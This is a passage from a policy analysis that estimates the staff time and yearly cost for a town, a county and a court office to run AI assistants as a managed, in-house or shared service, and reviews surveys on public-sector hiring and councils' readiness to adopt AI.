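Staff time costs $66.45 an hour, the average for American state and local governments in June 2026 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Wages make up $40.67 of that and benefits the rest. The average covers teachers and police officers as well as clerks, so it is only a rough guide to what these employees cost. Most of the other figures are assumptions, because there seem to be no published surveys of what small agencies pay for assistants or how long each job takes.

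- **Town.** Forty employees use the tool, at $25 a month each. To run its own platform instead, the town would need a technician for one day a week (400 hours a year) and $3,000 for hosting and model use. In the shared version, 50 agencies split a fixed cost of $300,000 and each also pays $3,000 for hosting.
- **County.** The chatbot answers questions about fees, opening hours and trash collection, and sends anything about benefits or appeals to an employee. Its monitoring takes 107 hours a year. That is the 73 hours for a low-stakes assistant plus 34, because a county changes about three times as many documents. The vendor charges $50,000, as in Riverside. An in-house version needs 525 hours of technical work, $10,000 for hosting and $15,000 for an outside security test. In the shared version, 25 counties split $500,000 and each pays $10,000 for hosting.
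- **Court office.** The assistant explains forms and deadlines, so it needs the high-stakes schedule of 323 monitoring hours, or about 121 if a central team runs the common tests. The vendor charges $40,000. An in-house version needs 525 technical hours, $5,000 for hosting and a $15,000 security test. Only ten courts share the $500,000, and each pays $5,000 for hosting.

The 525 hours are 30% of one employee's working year, the share Runyon suggested for the technical side of a court assistant. Each cell in the next table gives the agency's own hours under a managed service, in-house staff and a shared service, in that order.

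| Job | Town | County | Court office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 40 / 40 / 40 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Source documents | 10 / 10 / 10 | 60 / 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
| Testing | 15 / 15 / 10 | 107 / 107 / 63 | 323 / 323 / 121 |
| Contract | 20 / 5 / 10 | 60 / 20 / 30 | 60 / 20 / 30 |
| Security and privacy | 20 / 40 / 10 | 50 / 100 / 25 | 50 / 100 / 25 |
| Complaints and incidents | 10 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 40 / 40 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
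| Technical upkeep | 0 / 400 / 0 | 0 / 525 / 0 | 0 / 525 / 0 |
| **Total hours** | **115 / 520 / 90** | **417 / 952 / 318** | **653 / 1,188 / 396** |

Adding the payments to suppliers gives the yearly cost:

| Body and arrangement | Staff time | Outside payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, managed | $7,600 | $12,000 | $19,600 |
| Town, in-house | $34,600 | $3,000 | $37,600 |
| Town, shared | $6,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 |
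| County, managed | $27,700 | $50,000 | $77,700 |
| County, in-house | $63,300 | $25,000 | $88,300 |
| County, shared | $21,100 | $30,000 | $51,100 |
| Court office, managed | $43,400 | $40,000 | $83,400 |
| Court office, in-house | $78,900 | $20,000 | $98,900 |
| Court office, shared | $26,300 | $55,000 | $81,300 |

Even with a managed service, the county needs about eight hours a week from its own staff and the court office needs more than twelve. A purchase request that lists only the subscription would leave out about a third of the county's cost and half of the court's.

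The town needs more staff time than the 115 hours, which exclude the checking that every user has to do. If each of the 40 employees produces five AI drafts a week and spends five minutes checking each one, checking takes about 770 hours over 46 working weeks under any of the three arrangements. Many employees may skip this checking. *State and Local Government Workforce Survey Report 2026* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 28% of state and local employees said that nobody, or hardly anybody, reviewed AI-generated content.

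A drafting tool can make up for the town's 115 hours if each user saves about four minutes a week, after subtracting the time spent checking its drafts. But the savings are spread across 40 people, while the extra work falls on one or two. Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 British case studies and interviewed 35 people for *AI in Local Government*, and found that councils turned saved time into saved money only when they could cut an outside cost, such as a translation service. So a town that wants its clerk to do the testing will have to take another task away from the clerk.

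### Which assumptions change the ranking

Sharing is the cheapest arrangement in all three budgets, but only if enough agencies join. The shared service costs less than the vendor once the town's group has 29 members, the county's has 11 and the court's has 10. The court's group has exactly 10, so a single departure would make the vendor cheaper. Court forms and deadlines also differ from state to state, which makes it harder to find members who can use the same tests.

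The court's result also depends on what an hour of staff time costs. Sharing saves the court office 257 hours a year but adds $15,000 in outside payments, so it is cheaper overall only if an hour costs more than about $58. An hour from someone who can judge answers about probate probably costs more than that. At the average wage without benefits, $40.67, the vendor would be cheaper.

The vendor's price is the weakest assumption. If the county's vendor charged more than about $60,500, in-house staff would be cheaper than the managed service. Riverside pays less than that for an assistant that also answers the phone, but Everett pays $230,000 a year for its permit software. A county should get quotes before it rules out any arrangement.

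AI coding tools could also lower the in-house cost. The county's in-house version would match the vendor's price if the tools cut its technical work from 525 hours to 366. The town's version would match the vendor's price at about 130 hours a year, or two and a half hours a week. That seems possible for a simple drafting tool, though the town would still depend on one person.

Those in-house figures assume that an agency can buy exactly the hours it needs. At the same hourly cost, a full-time technologist who works 1,750 hours a year costs about $116,000. If the county hired one for this job alone and had no useful work to fill the other 1,225 hours, its in-house total would rise from $88,300 to about $170,000. The town's would rise from $37,600 to about $127,000. But most agencies have plenty of other technical work. The lower figures apply to an agency that already employs a technician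 with a free day a week, and the higher ones apply to an agency that would have to create a post.

Using AI for higher-stakes tasks affects how much the arrangements cost more than how they rank by cost. If the county let its chatbot answer questions about appeal deadlines and followed the court's testing schedule, managed and in-house costs would each rise by about $14,000 and the shared cost by about $4,000.

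### Can agencies hire the people?

American state and local governments now find it easier to hire information technology (IT) staff. Young surveyed 606 of their human resources managers in February and March 2026 for MissionSquare Research Institute's *State and Local Government Workforce Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 455 who answered a question about vacancies, 35% said IT posts were hard to fill, compared with 66% for engineers and 58% for police officers. The figure for IT was 69% in 2022, and no other occupation has improved as much since.

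Part of the improvement may reflect weaker demand. The share of employers with hiring freezes rose from 2% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, and employers aren't trying to fill frozen posts. Broad pay rises also became less common, falling from 62% of employers to 37%. The IT category covers everyone from help-desk staff to database administrators, and Young notes that private employers find software and AI engineers among the hardest people to recruit. The 35% figure therefore probably understates how hard it would be for a county to hire someone who can test a language model.

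Small employers seem to be having more trouble hiring than large ones. Of those with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, 51% told MissionSquare that hiring took longer than it had a year earlier, compared with 19% of those with 2,500 or more. The question covered only the change in hiring time, so small employers may still hire faster overall. But a longer search does more harm when the vacant post is the only technical one.

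Pay is a problem for some employers but not most. Young reports that 64% of respondents considered their wages competitive and 92% their benefits, though these are employers' opinions of their own offers and cover all occupations. A town that cannot match a technology company's salary might do better to offer remote work, which would let it recruit far beyond commuting distance. But only 11% of local governments offer regular full-time remote work, compared with 34% of states.

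Cuts to the federal workforce have created another source of recruits. About half of the state governments in the survey had hired former federal employees in the past year, but only 19% of local governments had. These hires were most common in management, finance and public safety, so they have probably not added many technologists.

A managed or shared service mostly needs staff that agencies can already find. Only 8% of the employers Young surveyed had trouble filling office and administrative posts, the lowest figure for any occupation. A careful clerk can keep the documents current and grade the system's answers about permit fees. The court office is an exception because its tester needs legal knowledge.

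An agency that can hire neither a technologist nor another clerk may be able to share a technologist with other agencies. Five towns could each use 350 hours of one person's time a year, for about $23,000 each. Some English councils already share whole data teams, and a few sent the LGA a joint response for that reason. The five towns would have to agree in advance who gets help first if two of their AI assistants fail in the same week.

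### What surveys of councils show about capacity

The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) appears to be the latest edition of its survey of AI in English councils. 104 councils responded, a third of the total. The barriers to AI they named most often were a lack of funding (62%), staff capabilities (56%) and staff capacity (52%).

Councils still needed skill when they bought from a vendor. About two-thirds of the councils using or exploring AI were paying outside suppliers or preparing to. Of those, 58% said knowing how to evaluate what suppliers offered was a moderate or great barrier, and 61% had similar trouble understanding how AI was built into a product. The contract manager and the tester would need these skills.

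The results probably make small councils look better than they are. Only 24% of district councils responded, compared with 47% of metropolitan ones, and councils without staff to spare for AI may also have lacked the staff to answer the survey. About 30 of the 104 responses also came unchanged from the survey's first edition, so the results were partly out of date when they were published.

Councils in the Australian state of Victoria have adopted AI much faster than they have set up governance for it. The law firm Maddocks surveyed 337 officers in 75 councils in September and October 2025 and another 100 officers in June 2026. IDM's *Victorian Councils' Widening AI Governance Gap* reports that the share who said their council used AI rose from 68% to 92%, while only about a third in each survey believed their council had a governance framework. In the later survey, 54% said AI mainly helped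 individuals with tasks such as drafting, and 2% said it was built into business processes or services.

These are percentages of officers, not councils, and officers from the same council often disagreed about what it had. Some councils may have a framework that their staff don't know about. For safety, that is not much better than having none, because an officer who doesn't know who owns the assistant can't report a wrong answer to that person. The second sample was small, and Maddocks sells advice on governance. But a rise of 24 points is too large to be chance alone, and Maddocks' *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports some progress on strategy since 2025.

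When asked what support they wanted, 83% of the officers chose legal guidance and 75% chose technical training. A central body could provide both once for all councils, but it could not supply the missing owner.

### Does size decide the matter?

*AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*, a Heriot-Watt University study by Blaha, Shorr and colleagues (2025), is the broadest attempt to compare councils by size. It scored 208 British councils from 1 to 5 on how well they manage data, how far they use AI, and how open their leaders and staff are to it. Larger councils generally scored higher on all three. In England, 60% of county councils scored 3 or higher for their use of AI, compared with fewer than 20% of the smaller district councils.

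The researchers also predicted each council's score from its population and number of elected seats, and looked for councils that did much better or worse than predicted. Orkney Islands and Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, are among the smallest in the country and scored higher than predicted. Ashford and Test Valley, two mid-sized English districts, scored lower than predicted. Blaha and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably predict readiness.

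Both findings can be true, because a correlation describes an average pattern, and individual councils can fall far from it. Suppose the correlation between size and score is 0.6, which most social scientists would call strong. Size then accounts for only 36% (0.6²) of the variation in scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 23% of councils one standard deviation smaller than average would still score above the national average.

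Beating a prediction is also easier than it sounds, because in a model like this roughly half of all councils will score above theirs, whatever they do. A small council that was predicted to score 1.8 and scored 2.4 still trails a large council that scored 3.

The study attributes the successful small councils' results to leadership, governance and clear strategy. That may be right, but the gap between a council's actual and predicted scores reflects everything the model left out, including money, luck and scoring mistakes. The researchers also counted support from leaders in the culture score, so high scorers would be expected to appear to have it.

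Some of the small councils that outperformed may have more staff than their populations suggest. Orkney has about as many residents as the town in the first budget, but its council runs schools and social care, so it employs far more people than an American town of that size. A prediction based on population and seats would not account for this. Orkney, the Western Isles and West Dunbartonshire, another small council that did well, are also in Scotland, where councils share national standards, training and expertise. Their results could be evidence for shared services as much as for local leadership, although the study finds that rural and island councils there still lack staff and money.

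Scoring from public documents probably exaggerates the advantage of size. Only 26 councils answered the researchers' questionnaire, so most of the scores come from websites, strategies, minutes and social media posts. Large councils have communications teams to write up their pilots, but a small council may do the same work and publish nothing. The researchers chose councils for which they could find enough information, which leaves out those that publish least, and in Wales they treated a lack of published material as a sign of low maturity. They used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help find documents and checked the results, but this could not reveal work that councils never published.

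The scores also measure readiness to adopt AI and expand its use, not how safely a council runs it. A council scores higher for having AI in several departments, but the scale doesn't measure whether the answers are correct or how quickly someone fixes the wrong ones. A town with one narrow assistant and a clerk who tests it every month would get a low score but might be safer than a council at level 5.

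The LGA's staffing figures measure large councils' advantage more directly. Among the 71 bodies that gave numbers, district councils had a median of three full-time-equivalent staff in data roles, while single-tier and county councils had a median of 24. Those roles include information governance and performance management, so a district's three people may include nobody who could examine an assistant's logs. But large councils are short of people too. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reports a survey in which 93% of responding county councils said limited staff capacity was holding back wider use of AI.

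A large council has more specialists, but it also has more systems for them to look after. This matters in England, where the government is asking areas with two tiers of councils to merge them into fewer, larger ones. Fenning suggests that the new councils may be able to support more specialist expertise. If five districts with three data staff each became one council, it would have 15, enough for some to specialise and to cover one another's holidays. But it would also inherit five sets of software, fee schedules and web pages, which the same 15 people would have to combine before an AI assistant could answer from them reliably.
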